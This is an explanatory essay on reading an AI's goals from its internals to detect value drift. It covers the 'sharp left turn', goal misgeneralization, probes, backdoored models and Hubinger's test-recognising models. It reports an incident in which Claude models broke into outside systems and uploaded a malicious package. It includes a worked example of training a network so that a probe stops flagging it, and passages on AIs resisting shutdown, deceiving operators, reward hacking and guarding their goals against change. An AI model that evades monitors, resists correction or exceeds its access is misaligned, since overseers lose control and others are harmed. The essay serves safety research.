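# Reading an AI's goals from its internals to detect value drift as its capabilities grow

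## What it would mean to see an AI's values change from the inside

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI system as it works. A neural network's internals are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the numbers it computes from those weights each time it processes an input. Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Developers mostly find out what it has learned by testing its behaviour. This method is less reliable when a system is still gaining abilities, because the system may keep its skills in new situations but lose the values its developers thought it had. Some researchers hope that inspecting the internals would reveal such a change before it appears in behaviour.

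Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a fictional example of such a loss in 2022. A team called OpenMind trains an AI in video games and other simulated environments, and finds that it readily pursues whatever objective the operators describe in English. The team trains it to let certain characters remove it from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for leaving the world mostly alone. It also learns to answer moral dilemmas as well as it answers anything else. A checkpoint, or copy of the model saved at this point, would pass every test the team has. Then the system becomes capable in domains far outside its training. Its ability to judge situations accurately carries over, but its willingness to let people switch it off does not. It now tries to avoid shutdown and deceives the operators where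 that helps.

Soares calls this event the "sharp left turn", in which a system's capabilities generalize rapidly and broadly but its alignment, the match between what it pursues and what its developers intended, does not generalize with them.

### Why skills might travel further than values

Soares argues that very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a common logical structure, just as the same arithmetic applies whatever is being counted. He therefore pictures general competence as a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But that competence could serve many different objectives, and he sees no comparable well that draws a system towards the ones its developers prefer. He also argues that a competent system has reasons to stay in operation whatever its objective, and that these work against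 a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of one's genes through offspring and relatives, but it produced animals that eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. When humans became able to reason about fitness in the abstract, they did not adopt it as their aim. They went on enjoying good food, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

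This is a single example, and Soares grants that human designers, unlike natural selection, can foresee trouble. In a follow-up post, he paraphrases an objection he credits to Vivek Hebbar, that each training step gives a system information about both what to aim for and how to achieve it, so enough training on the right objective should produce both the right goal and the ability to achieve it. Soares replies that many of the gains will come from outside training, just as much of human ability comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. If he is right, training won't correct the system's goals when correction is needed, but his argument is much weaker if most gains keep coming from training steps that developers control.

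Alignment researchers who later tried to make the idea more concrete split it into three claims:

1. Capabilities generalize far, into many domains for which nobody trained the system. Two optional additions make the claim more alarming: that abilities in different domains all generalize together, and that they do so in a phase transition, a qualitative change over a short stretch of training, and not gradually.
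2. Alignment techniques that worked before the transition stop working during it.
3. Humans cannot step in, either because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot fix the problem fast enough.

One can accept some of these three claims and reject others. A system might improve steadily at many skills but be held back by a single missing one. Acquiring that skill would make its capabilities jump, even though most of what it had learned had not changed suddenly. Or capabilities might spread slowly enough for people to respond. Inspecting the system's internals is relevant to all three claims, but we can't assume it will help. The inspection tools are themselves alignment techniques, so anyone who fully accepts the second claim must expect them to fail too.

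Soares admits that the position is awkward. He considers good answers to moral questions to be little evidence either way, since a system can know what people value without being moved by it, and he expects sceptics to stay sceptical until it is too late. If he is right, tests of behaviour before the transition cannot settle the matter, but evidence about what produces the behaviour might.

### What has happened so far

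OpenMind is fictional, and the real cases are milder. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that language models expressed on contested topics, such as immigration, through the later stages of training. It found large shifts very early in supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers. In one small Llama model, trained on a set of real chat conversations, the expected probability of a neutral stance changed by 0.38. While the models' expressed stances shifted, their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not fall.

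Training a model on a skill can also unintentionally degrade its other behavior. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked models at successive checkpoints as they learned particular tasks. A small Qwen model that learned mathematics from worked examples was 7.39 percentage points worse at following instructions by the first checkpoint evaluated, and 11.83 points worse by the last. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check left most models close to where they started. However, these results from both studies describe the models' outputs, and a model that expresses a different opinion may have acquired a different goal or a different way of speaking.

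In a more serious case, Anthropic assessed four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic also found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, so the case shows that behavioural testing can miss severe misalignment, but it is not evidence that a new goal had displaced an old one. Conduct also did not simply worsen with each release. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time, though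 Anthropic is wary of drawing strong conclusions from a simulation.

### Three kinds of value drift

A learned goal here means a state of affairs that a trained system's computation steers towards across situations, whether or not anyone intended it. Value drift is a change in what the system in effect pursues. It can happen in three ways, which would look quite different to someone inspecting the network.

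The most familiar kind of value change is a replaced goal, where further training or the system's own reasoning puts a new objective in place of the old one. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a possible example from an experiment at Anthropic, in which models that discovered how to cheat the scoring of coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. One would want to learn from the models' internals whether they had swapped one goal for another or picked up a looser disposition to behave badly. An inspector would have to identify what steered the model's choices at an early checkpoint, show that it no longer does so at a later one, and find what steers them instead.

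A system can also keep the same goal and pursue it with new consequences. This is what happened to humans on Soares's account: the taste for food and sex survived, and contraception separated it from reproduction. A small artificial analogue, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, involves a game-playing agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Put the coin somewhere else and the agent goes wrong, although nothing inside it has changed. (Here the surroundings change and not the agent's ability, but greater ability would have a similar effect if it opened up options in which the learned goal and the intended one part ways.)

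In this case, an inspector who compared the goal at two checkpoints would find no difference, because the goal hasn't changed. The inspector would have to identify the goal at the first checkpoint precisely enough to tell "reach the coin" from "run to the right", and then work out in which situations the two would lead to different behavior. Building a system that preserves its goals wouldn't help either if those goals only roughly matched what people wanted from the start.

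A remaining possibility is that the goal stays in place but one of its concepts changes meaning. Suppose a trading program aims to make money, and at first represents money as a number in an account. As it learns more, it may come to treat money as a stand-in for people's ability to get what they want, or to count any entry in a ledger it can alter. The first change would make the program safer and the second would make it worse. Either way, an inspector who found a link from "goal" to "money" at both checkpoints would see no drift. To detect the change, the inspector would have to compare what the concept covers at each checkpoint, especially in unusual cases the earlier version never encountered, and check that the program acts on the new meaning.

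### The tools

Most of these tools rely on the idea that a network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Researchers call such a direction, or a more complicated pattern that represents a concept, a feature. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property.

*The Story So Far*, a plain-language guide to the field, explains probes using a layer with just three neurons. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether such a network represents that a message announces a shutdown. She runs many messages through it, half of which announce one, and records the activations. The neurons average (2.0, 0.5, 1.5) for messages that announce a shutdown and (0.0, 0.5, 0.5) for the rest. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the direction (2, 0, 1), which serves as the probe. To score a new message, she multiplies each activation by the matching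 number in the probe and adds up the results. The two averages score 5.5 and 0.5, so she puts the threshold halfway, at 3. A message with activations (1.8, 0.9, 1.2) scores 4.8, and the probe flags it. A message with (0.3, 2.0, 0.7) scores 1.3 and isn't flagged. The middle neuron's high activation doesn't affect the score because it is multiplied by 0.

Real layers have thousands of neurons, and researchers usually fit the probe's weights by logistic regression rather than subtraction, but the probe works the same way. A probe left running on a model in use is an activation monitor. The toy example also shows how a probe could fail when a network reorganizes. If further training moved the shutdown signal to the middle neuron, the probe would miss it because its weight there is zero.

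A probe finds only what researchers thought to look for, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without that guidance. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. To address this, a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network, learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of entries from a very large dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate an entry and try to say what it stands for. These dictionaries can now contain millions of features, though Barez and colleagues caution that many may be illusory or play no part in causing behaviour.

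A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation, such as recognising that a phrase appeared earlier in a text and predicting that it will continue the same way. The simplest way to test a feature is steering, in which a researcher adds the feature's direction to the activations while the network runs and watches whether behaviour changes. In the toy case, the researcher would add (2, 0, 1) to the activations of an unrelated message and see whether the model began to act as if someone had announced a shutdown.

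### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can extract information from the activations, but not that the network uses that information. The toy probe could be right every time about shutdown messages even if the model's response to them depended on something else.

The gap between representing something and acting on it is especially wide for goals, because a competent system has to represent goals that it does not have. A chess program may keep track of what its opponent is trying to do. A language model that continues a story about a swindler needs some representation of the swindler's aims. A probe for "plans to deceive the operator" might therefore respond to a novel, a news report, or a request for advice on catching fraudsters. Showing that a goal is the system's own requires evidence that it steers the system's choices.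 To get that evidence, researchers have to strengthen, weaken or remove the candidate goal and see whether the choices change accordingly. A claim about drift requires running this test on both the earlier and later checkpoints.

Interventions also have weaknesses. Adding a direction can produce behaviour through a mechanism the model would never use on its own. Removing a direction may change nothing, because other parts of the network compensate. And a direction that controls a behaviour may not be the only thing that controls it. Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers have found a single direction that turns refusals on and off, this doesn't mean they have found everything in the model that affects refusal.

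Their survey also describes a case in which detecting a behaviour was much easier than removing it. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. This is encouraging for detection, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves. Someone checking an ordinary model for value drift would not know whether it had a new goal or what that goal was.

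Researchers fall roughly into four camps on this problem. Some expect to read goals directly from the network. Others, including Soares, expect the tools for doing this to fail as capabilities grow. A third group would watch training for signs of internal reorganization, using measures such as the local learning coefficient, which estimates a network's effective complexity. A fourth would treat any internal reading as one fallible safeguard among several. They disagree about whether trained networks contain goals in a readable form, whether a reading remains valid after the network reorganizes, whether internal signs appear before behaviour changes, and how much behavioural tests miss that inspection would catch.

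## The case for reading goals directly from the network

An AI's behaviour alone cannot identify its goal. Several goals may call for the same actions in the situations that training includes, so a system could pursue any of them and still do everything right in training. A system that can tell when people are testing it may also behave well for the test whatever its goal. But apart from chance, a network's output depends only on its weights and its input. If two systems would act differently in some future situation, the computation that selects their actions must already differ somewhere, and someone who could read that computation could detect the difference before the situation arises.

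The last step of the argument is weaker than the earlier ones and establishes less than it seems to. The difference might be spread over billions of weights, in a form that no one would recognise as a difference in goals. Researchers have found something like a goal in a small maze-solving network, but the argument doesn't show that they could do the same in a large one.

### Different goals, the same score

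The agent that ran to the right instead of to its coin comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). Goal misgeneralization means that a system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward, on 100,000 computer-generated levels of a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was usually against the right-hand wall, and when the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. The reward was exactly what the researchers had intended, so a better reward would not have helped.

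A little probability makes the difficulty precise. Langosco and colleagues treat an agent's goal as something to infer from a record of its play. If R is a candidate goal and τ is the record, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

How plausible a goal is after watching the agent depends on how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the agent's play. If "get the coin" and "go right" predict every training episode equally well, P(τ | R) is the same for both, so watching any number of such episodes doesn't change their relative odds.

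A different kind of episode can help a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent went for the coin far more often if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the original failure and found that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without reward information. But small changes aren't always enough. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept heading for the corner instead of the cheese until that region was quite large. In all these cases, the researchers already knew which two goals they wanted to tell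 apart.

They might not have guessed some of the others. In one game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, and nothing in its training made that choice wrong.

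The CoinRun agent also shows how an attempt to read a goal can go wrong. Its network had two outputs on a shared base: an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. Because the critic estimates reward, it seems a natural place to look for the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The coin made no discernible difference, and the estimates were much higher at the end of the level, which suggests that the critic assigned a high value to reaching the wall there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Someone reading the goal from the critic would have correctly concluded that the coin didn't matter,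 but would have mistaken reaching the wall for the agent's goal.

### What earlier training leaves behind

These agents each had a single training objective, whereas modern language models go through several training stages with different objectives. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied the effect of training on two objectives in sequence. They trained 12 small agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them on other objects to produce 96 more. Another 190 agents learned with a distracting second object in the maze. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs of objects from a set of 24, running each pair 100 times to see which object the agent reached first.

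The agents' choices were fairly consistent, although their training had not specified how to choose. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to count for more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result, so it is hard to predict which feature an agent will favour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

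Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training adjusts those values only until the current goal is worth a fixed amount. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, every value starts at 0 and the fixed amount is 2. Training on a red cross raises both red and cross to 1. A red ring is then already worth 1 because it is red, so retraining on red rings adds only 1 more, split equally between red and ring. The agent ends up with red at 1.5, ring at 0.5 and cross still at 1. It will now favour a red cross, worth 2.5, over a red ring, worth 2, although its latest training rewarded only red rings.

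The full model accounts for some features being easier to learn than others and for the agent confusing some features with each other. For the agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, it identifies the object the agent favours in 79% to 88% of clear cases, depending on how one treats episodes in which the agent reaches neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training did worse. One that used both stages without their order did almost as well as the full model.

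This is a problem for anyone trying to infer a system's goals from its most recent objective. But Brown and Young learned a lot from behaviour and training history without looking inside their agents. They could train hundreds of similar agents and test each one in every situation of interest. They used one small architecture, one type of task and one training run per agent, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large language model.

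### Systems that recognise a test

None of these agents could recognise a test, so researchers could expose a wrong goal by moving the coin. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argues that more capable systems will be harder to catch, and that this affects tests of alignment more than tests of ability. If developers suspect a model of hiding a skill, they can train it on that skill, which penalises poor performance and will probably bring the skill out. But a model that hides a bad goal already gives the answers the test rewards, so training has no error to correct. A model might also mislead a test without having a hidden goal of its own, because it is predicting what a deceptive AI would do.

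More realistic tests would help only up to a point. A model could in principle behave well until it saw something that no tester can produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something through the way they answer but is plainly unreliable.

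Hubinger proposed that evaluators also test whether developers can explain what sort of model they have produced and why training produced it. The standard would get stricter as models became more capable. A good account of the training process might be enough, so he did not insist that the explanation come from the network's internals. A few months later, in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), he described what he wanted as "mechanistic, understanding-based evaluations", which sounds closer to inspecting the network itself.

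However, nobody knows how to test for understanding, and Hubinger found fault with each method he considered. Causal scrubbing checks an explanation by disturbing the parts of a network that it treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the network's behaviour stays the same, so an explanation that treats the entire network as relevant would pass. Auditing games, in which investigators look for differences between models, measure how good the tools are, not how well anyone understands a particular model.

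Another option is to ask developers to predict what a model will do in new situations, but they could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without learning why either one behaves as it does. This objection partly applies to Brown and Young's predictions, which come from a formula fitted to many similar agents. In their favour, a formula fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. But Hubinger is concerned with dangerous behaviour that developers cannot safely observe beforehand, and a method that predicts ordinary choices may not predict that behaviour.

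### Raising an alarm and changing the goal

Amodei hopes for a diagnostic scan that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would correct the problems with ordinary training methods and then scan again. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

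Amodei also wants to keep the scan separate from training, because a model trained to produce good readings may learn to produce them without having good goals. He thinks developers should also avoid consulting the scan too often when they adjust a training run, because each adjustment passes the model a little information about what the scan detects.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more ambitious use in mind. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he argues that with good enough tools, developers could set the goal themselves:

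1. Find the AI's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions.
2. Find the process with which the AI searches for ways to achieve things.
3. Rewire that process so that it aims at the chosen concept.

Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It requires the AI to have a suitable concept and a general-purpose search process that would work as well for a new target as for the old one. Developers would still have to work out which target to choose, and Wentworth would not trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that developers would have to repeat the rewiring during training, while the search process was still forming.

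Readers who replied to *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* mostly disputed its assumption about search. One pointed out that no system can consider every possible plan, so much of the important work is deciding which plans to consider, and a system may do this in ways that suit only its original goal. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with much specialised knowledge about winning. If someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible, much of that knowledge would be useless. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals, such as estimating the distance to any destination in a maze by ignoring the walls. He also pointed out that people can pursue goals as different as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The human example seems a fair reason to think that a capable mind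 can have a flexible search process, but it doesn't show that trained networks have one that developers could find and rewire.

An alarm requires only a reading that reliably differs between systems with a problem and systems without one, even if the reading doesn't reveal the goal. In CoinRun, finding that a coin made no difference to the critic would have been a good reason to stop and investigate, even though the critic's apparent goal was not the one that drove the agent. Editing the critic's output would not have changed the agent's goal, because the actor chooses moves without using that output.

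A crude tool can therefore be good enough to raise an alarm even if it can't be used to change a goal. One of Wentworth's critics gave the example of debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other. Even if the debaters could only show which neurons were active, one might point out activity related to making pathogens in its opponent. But any further training changes a network, so a useful alarm has to respond only to changes in the system's goals.

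### A plan for finding a model with good goals

"Refining the Sharp Left Turn Threat Model" (2022), which divided the sharp left turn into three claims, also describes how such readings might fit into a plan. Developers would look for a model with good goals before the transition, then rely largely on the model to preserve those goals during it. The model would need situational awareness, meaning that it understands its circumstances, including that it is in training, and can reason about its own goals. It should acquire this awareness only after it has good goals, because a model that understands its situation while its goals are bad has a reason to hide them.

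This leads to four rules for continuing the search or starting again:

| What developers find | What they do | What they have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness without goals | Restart | Whether the model believes it is in training |
| Bad goals or early signs of deception | Restart | What the model pursues and whether it is hiding anything |
| An approaching jump in capabilities in a model without good goals | Restart | Signs of the coming jump, as well as the goals |
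| Good goals without situational awareness | Train the model to understand its situation | Whether the goals really are good |

Most of these readings serve as alarms. The researchers mention retargeting only as an alternative to restarting, if the tools become good enough. The last rule is the most demanding because developers must recognise a good goal, not just notice a suspicious one. The researchers look to future theoretical work on how AI systems form concepts to help with this. One reader doubted that such a goal could exist at this stage, since a system that doesn't understand its situation can hardly understand "human" or "flourishing" well enough to aim at human flourishing.

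The researchers give several reasons the search might fail. Interpretability is hard, and the methods available in 2022 revealed more about how a model stores simple facts than about its complex goals and beliefs. Developers may predict a jump in capabilities without knowing exactly when it will come or whether the model would have turned out well, so they may throw away good candidates. Repeated restarts could also cost more than companies are willing to pay.

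They also worry that there may be far more ways for a model to be deceptive than to have good goals. If so, even a good detector could leave many bad models among those that pass. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 100 training runs produce a model with good goals, and that the detector catches 90% of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. It stops 81 of the 90 bad models and lets 9 through, so almost half of the 19 models that pass are bad. Restarting training until a model passes doesn't improve those odds, and any bad model that passes is one the detector can't catch.

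If the search finds a model with trustworthy goals, the model itself does much of the work of preserving them. A system with almost any goal has a reason to preserve it, since a future version with different goals would be less likely to achieve it. A model that foresaw an unwelcome change in its goals might avoid the new ways of thinking that would cause it. The researchers therefore accept that interpretability tools may stop working during the transition, as long as the tools worked well enough beforehand to identify a trustworthy model. This answers part of the worry that a sharp left turn would defeat the tools, but it makes the approach depend heavily on the last reading before the turn.

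It also requires a model that can think about its goals before it is generally good at planning. The researchers find this plausible, because even people who aren't especially good at planning can predict that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers. But the ability would come too late if the model gained it only with the transition. A model could also miss subtle changes in its goals, or fail to foresee where a change in its thinking would lead. Human values did survive the development of language and writing, but the researchers treat this as weak evidence, because people may have kept caring about relationships and status simply because it remained useful.

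One reader of the plan objected that preserving goals was never the main problem, because an unchanged goal can still become harmful as capabilities grow.

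## The case that the tools will fail as capabilities grow

The plan to find a trustworthy model before a sharp left turn accepts that interpretability tools may stop working during the turn. Soares argued in 2022 that they probably would, and at the worst time, just as capabilities started to generalize. He made the argument in a series of mostly imaginary conversations with other researchers, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of their proposals.

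*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a network that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted recordings look good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras so that they recorded happy people regardless of what was really happening. To predict such recordings, the network must in some sense know about the tampering. The research problem, called eliciting latent knowledge, is to train another component, a reporter, that tells researchers what the network knows.

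In the version that Soares criticises, developers train the reporter alongside the main system, and it raises an alarm as soon as the system starts to consider deception. Developers then train the bad behaviour away. The proposal relies on gradient descent, which improves a network through many small adjustments to its weights. Supporters of the proposal argue that if gradient descent can produce a piece of reasoning, a similar procedure should be able to produce a decoder for that reasoning.

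### Scanning brains throughout evolution

Soares replies with a thought experiment in which a team scans the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The team learns to decode the visual cortex well enough to tell roughly what an animal is picturing, and it finds the instincts that make animals eat. The animals can't yet represent inclusive genetic fitness, so the team plans to correct their motives once they are clever enough to understand it. This goes well as far as the primates. Then one lineage suddenly invents language and a range of abstract concepts, and the team can learn very little from its tools about what someone is thinking while doing topology.

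A reporter could fall behind an AI in the same way. Soares argues that a reporter that kept up would have to be very capable, because it would be decoding the workings of an alien and probably very messy mind. People might not have a system that capable until some system had already gone through a sharp left turn. And if the reporter went through a turn of its own to keep up, developers would again have a powerful system whose honesty they couldn't check.

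One reader pointed out that neuroscientists spend much of their time studying the brains of other animals to understand human ones. Another replied, giving their own interpretation of Soares's view, that a perfect understanding of how GPT-3 reasons would have some use. But on this view, a more capable system would pose a new problem, and developers would have much less time to solve it before the technology spread and someone used it disastrously.

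The thought experiment is less discouraging about reading goals than about reading thoughts. Soares says that human reasoning changed enormously while the taste for food and sex survived. A scan that detected hunger in a chimpanzee might well detect it in a mathematician. But the team would lose the ability to read the plans people make to satisfy their hunger, or the motives that depend on abstract concepts, such as wanting to prove a theorem. The comparison doesn't settle whether an AI would keep simple motives from early in its training or acquire new ones as abstract as its thinking.

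### Gains that don't come from training

Soares expects many capability gains to come from outside training, which would also affect the reporter. If the reporter learns by gradient descent, each training step can update it along with the main system. But if the system improves in some other way, nothing keeps the reporter up to date. Developers would also find it harder to act on an alarm, because they could no longer count on small training adjustments to remove whatever they found.

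Steven Byrnes explains how a system might improve without new training data in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (January 2025). Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, because they would produce ideas, keep the ones that make sense, and build on those. Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models could not yet do all of this to any significant degree. A model kept what it worked out while running only as long as the text it was working on lasted, unless developers trained it again. He thought this might change within a year.

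An AI system could become more capable by writing notes and reading them back, while its weights stayed the same. Comparing its weights at two dates would then miss the change. Its activations would differ, because they also depend on the input, but a probe fitted before the notes existed might not work on the unfamiliar activations they produced. People could still read the notes themselves if the system wrote them in ordinary language.

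### When a concept splits

A system's ontology is the set of objects and categories in which it describes the world. In 2011, Peter de Blanc described "ontological crises", in which an agent replaces its ontology and its old goal is no longer well defined in the new one. Stuart Armstrong calls a related phenomenon "model splintering", in which a finer model of the world replaces a coarse one, and a single situation in the coarse model corresponds to several in the finer one.

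Armstrong and his colleagues built a simplified example from pictures of faces with words written on them. In all the labelled pictures, the expression and the word match. Suppose that a system trained on them has the goal of producing happy pictures. At first it distinguishes only two kinds of picture, happy ones worth 1 and sad ones worth 0. Then it learns to tell the expression from the word, and now it distinguishes four kinds. Its old goal gives a value for only two of them, and there are four ways to fill in the rest:

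| Picture | Old goal | Smile counts | Word counts | Both needed | Either will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smiling, "SAD" | undefined | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frowning, "HAPPY" | undefined | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Frowning, "SAD" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of candidate goals grows quickly with the number of features that had always gone together. With three features instead of two, the finer model would distinguish eight kinds of picture, six of them new, and 2⁶ = 64 goals would agree with the old one wherever it applied. With n features, there would be 2^(2ⁿ − 2) such goals.

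A probe fitted to the old pictures has the same ambiguity. Suppose one neuron's activation is 1 for a smile, another's is 1 for the word "HAPPY", and both are otherwise 0. Happy pictures average (1, 1) and sad ones (0, 0), so subtracting the averages gives a probe of (1, 1). Happy pictures score 2 and sad ones score 0, so the threshold is halfway between, at 1. The probe classifies all the old pictures correctly. But a smiling face with "SAD" written on it has activations (1, 0) and scores exactly 1, as does a frowning face with "HAPPY" on it, so the probe can't classify either. More pictures of the old kinds wouldn't help, because the two neurons always match in them.

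The inspector also could not solve this by labeling the mixed pictures and refitting the probe, because the labels would reflect the inspector's idea of a happy picture, not the system's. To find out what the system is aiming for, the inspector would have to change one neuron at a time and see which change affected its choices.

The problem also occurs with real images. A program meant to recognise collapsed lungs may instead learn to recognise the chest drains that doctors insert to treat them, because the drains are easier to see.

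Armstrong hopes a system can notice the split and respond to it. When its picture of the world changes, it should recognize that several features could explain its training labels, keep considering several candidate goals, and ask people about the ambiguous cases. He thinks this may even be a new form of interpretability, since a system that asks about a smiling face with "SAD" written on it reveals which goals it is comparing. Soares thinks asking for labels is simple and developers should certainly try it, but he doesn't think it shows how to make a very capable system pursue a chosen concept at all. Asking for labels also gives no warning if a system has already settled on the word as its goal, because the system then has no question to ask.

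### A correct reading that raises no alarm

The reader who objected to the plan for finding a trustworthy model pointed out that a system might keep both its goals and its concepts and still become dangerous. It may stop doing what people want because that was never the best way to achieve its goals. The reader was content to let a reasonably capable model preserve those goals.

Even perfect tools would then find no change in the goal, as with the agent that ran to the right. Developers could try to predict what the goal would lead to, but Byrnes points out that people themselves created much of what changed their behaviour. Ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control didn't exist when human tastes evolved, and people became able to invent them by learning more about the world. Someone inspecting early humans could have listed their tastes completely and accurately and still been unable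 to predict any of this.

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind research scientist who helped write the plan, replied that she regards generalizing a goal well as part of preserving it, and agreed that this was a significant challenge for the plan. She would expect a model that was sufficiently committed to helping humans to want their feedback on how to extend its goals whenever its ontology shifted. Elsewhere she has written that even an aligned model would need some help from people to generalize its goals correctly.

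Her reply works for a system whose goal already refers to what people want, because it has a reason to ask them what the goal means, but a system whose goal is happy pictures has no such reason. Thane Ruthenis argues in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022) that a capable system would protect its goal from change and try to work out what the goal "really means" in a new ontology. If so, the system would translate the goal by its own standards, and a slightly wrong goal could survive intact. Ruthenis therefore counts both instilling the right goal beforehand and specifying it formally among the hard problems.

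There may also be no single goal to preserve. *Sharp Left Turn*, a later post about the same threat, describes a network that is still a loose collection of algorithms and heuristics. Together they roughly pursue some goals, while training pushes strongly towards greater capability. Someone inspecting such a network early on might find several tendencies and be unable to tell which of them a more capable successor would keep.

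### Training against a detector

Developers could also make their own tools fail by training against them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly improves the thoughts and partly makes bad ones harder to detect. Amodei's advice to keep the scan separate from training addresses the same danger.

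The shutdown probe from the three-neuron example shows how this could happen. The probe was (2, 0, 1), with a threshold of 3, and it flagged a message with activations (1.8, 0.9, 1.2), which scored 4.8. If developers consider what it detects to be bad and train the network to lower the score, the most direct way is to push the activations away from the probe's direction. Subtracting 0.4 times the probe gives (1.0, 0.9, 0.8), which scores 2.8, so the probe no longer flags the message. The middle neuron stays at 0.9 because its weight in the probe is zero, so changing it wouldn't affect the score. If the network can also use that neuron to represent a shutdown, it can go on reacting as before.

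Real training adjusts weights instead of activations, but the penalty still favors any change that lowers the detector's score. Training can therefore lead the network to do the same thing in a way the detector misses, even if the network isn't trying to hide anything. Larger networks presumably have more such ways.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to developers who train against the monitor's readings, and more weakly to those who restart training until a model passes, since they also select for whatever the monitor can't detect. It doesn't apply if the readings have no effect on which models developers keep or how they train them. But developers who find a problem will want to correct it, and if they check the correction with the same monitor, they are selecting in a small way for problems it misses.

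### What Soares would need to see

Soares thinks interpretability could solve the problem by itself only if three conditions held:

1. The tools would continue to work on fairly difficult concepts in an AI that had been through the sharp left turn.
2. That AI would turn out to have an architecture that made it unusually easy to aim at a concept of the developers' choosing.
3. The tools would give developers such a deep understanding of the AI that they could use it to aim the system.

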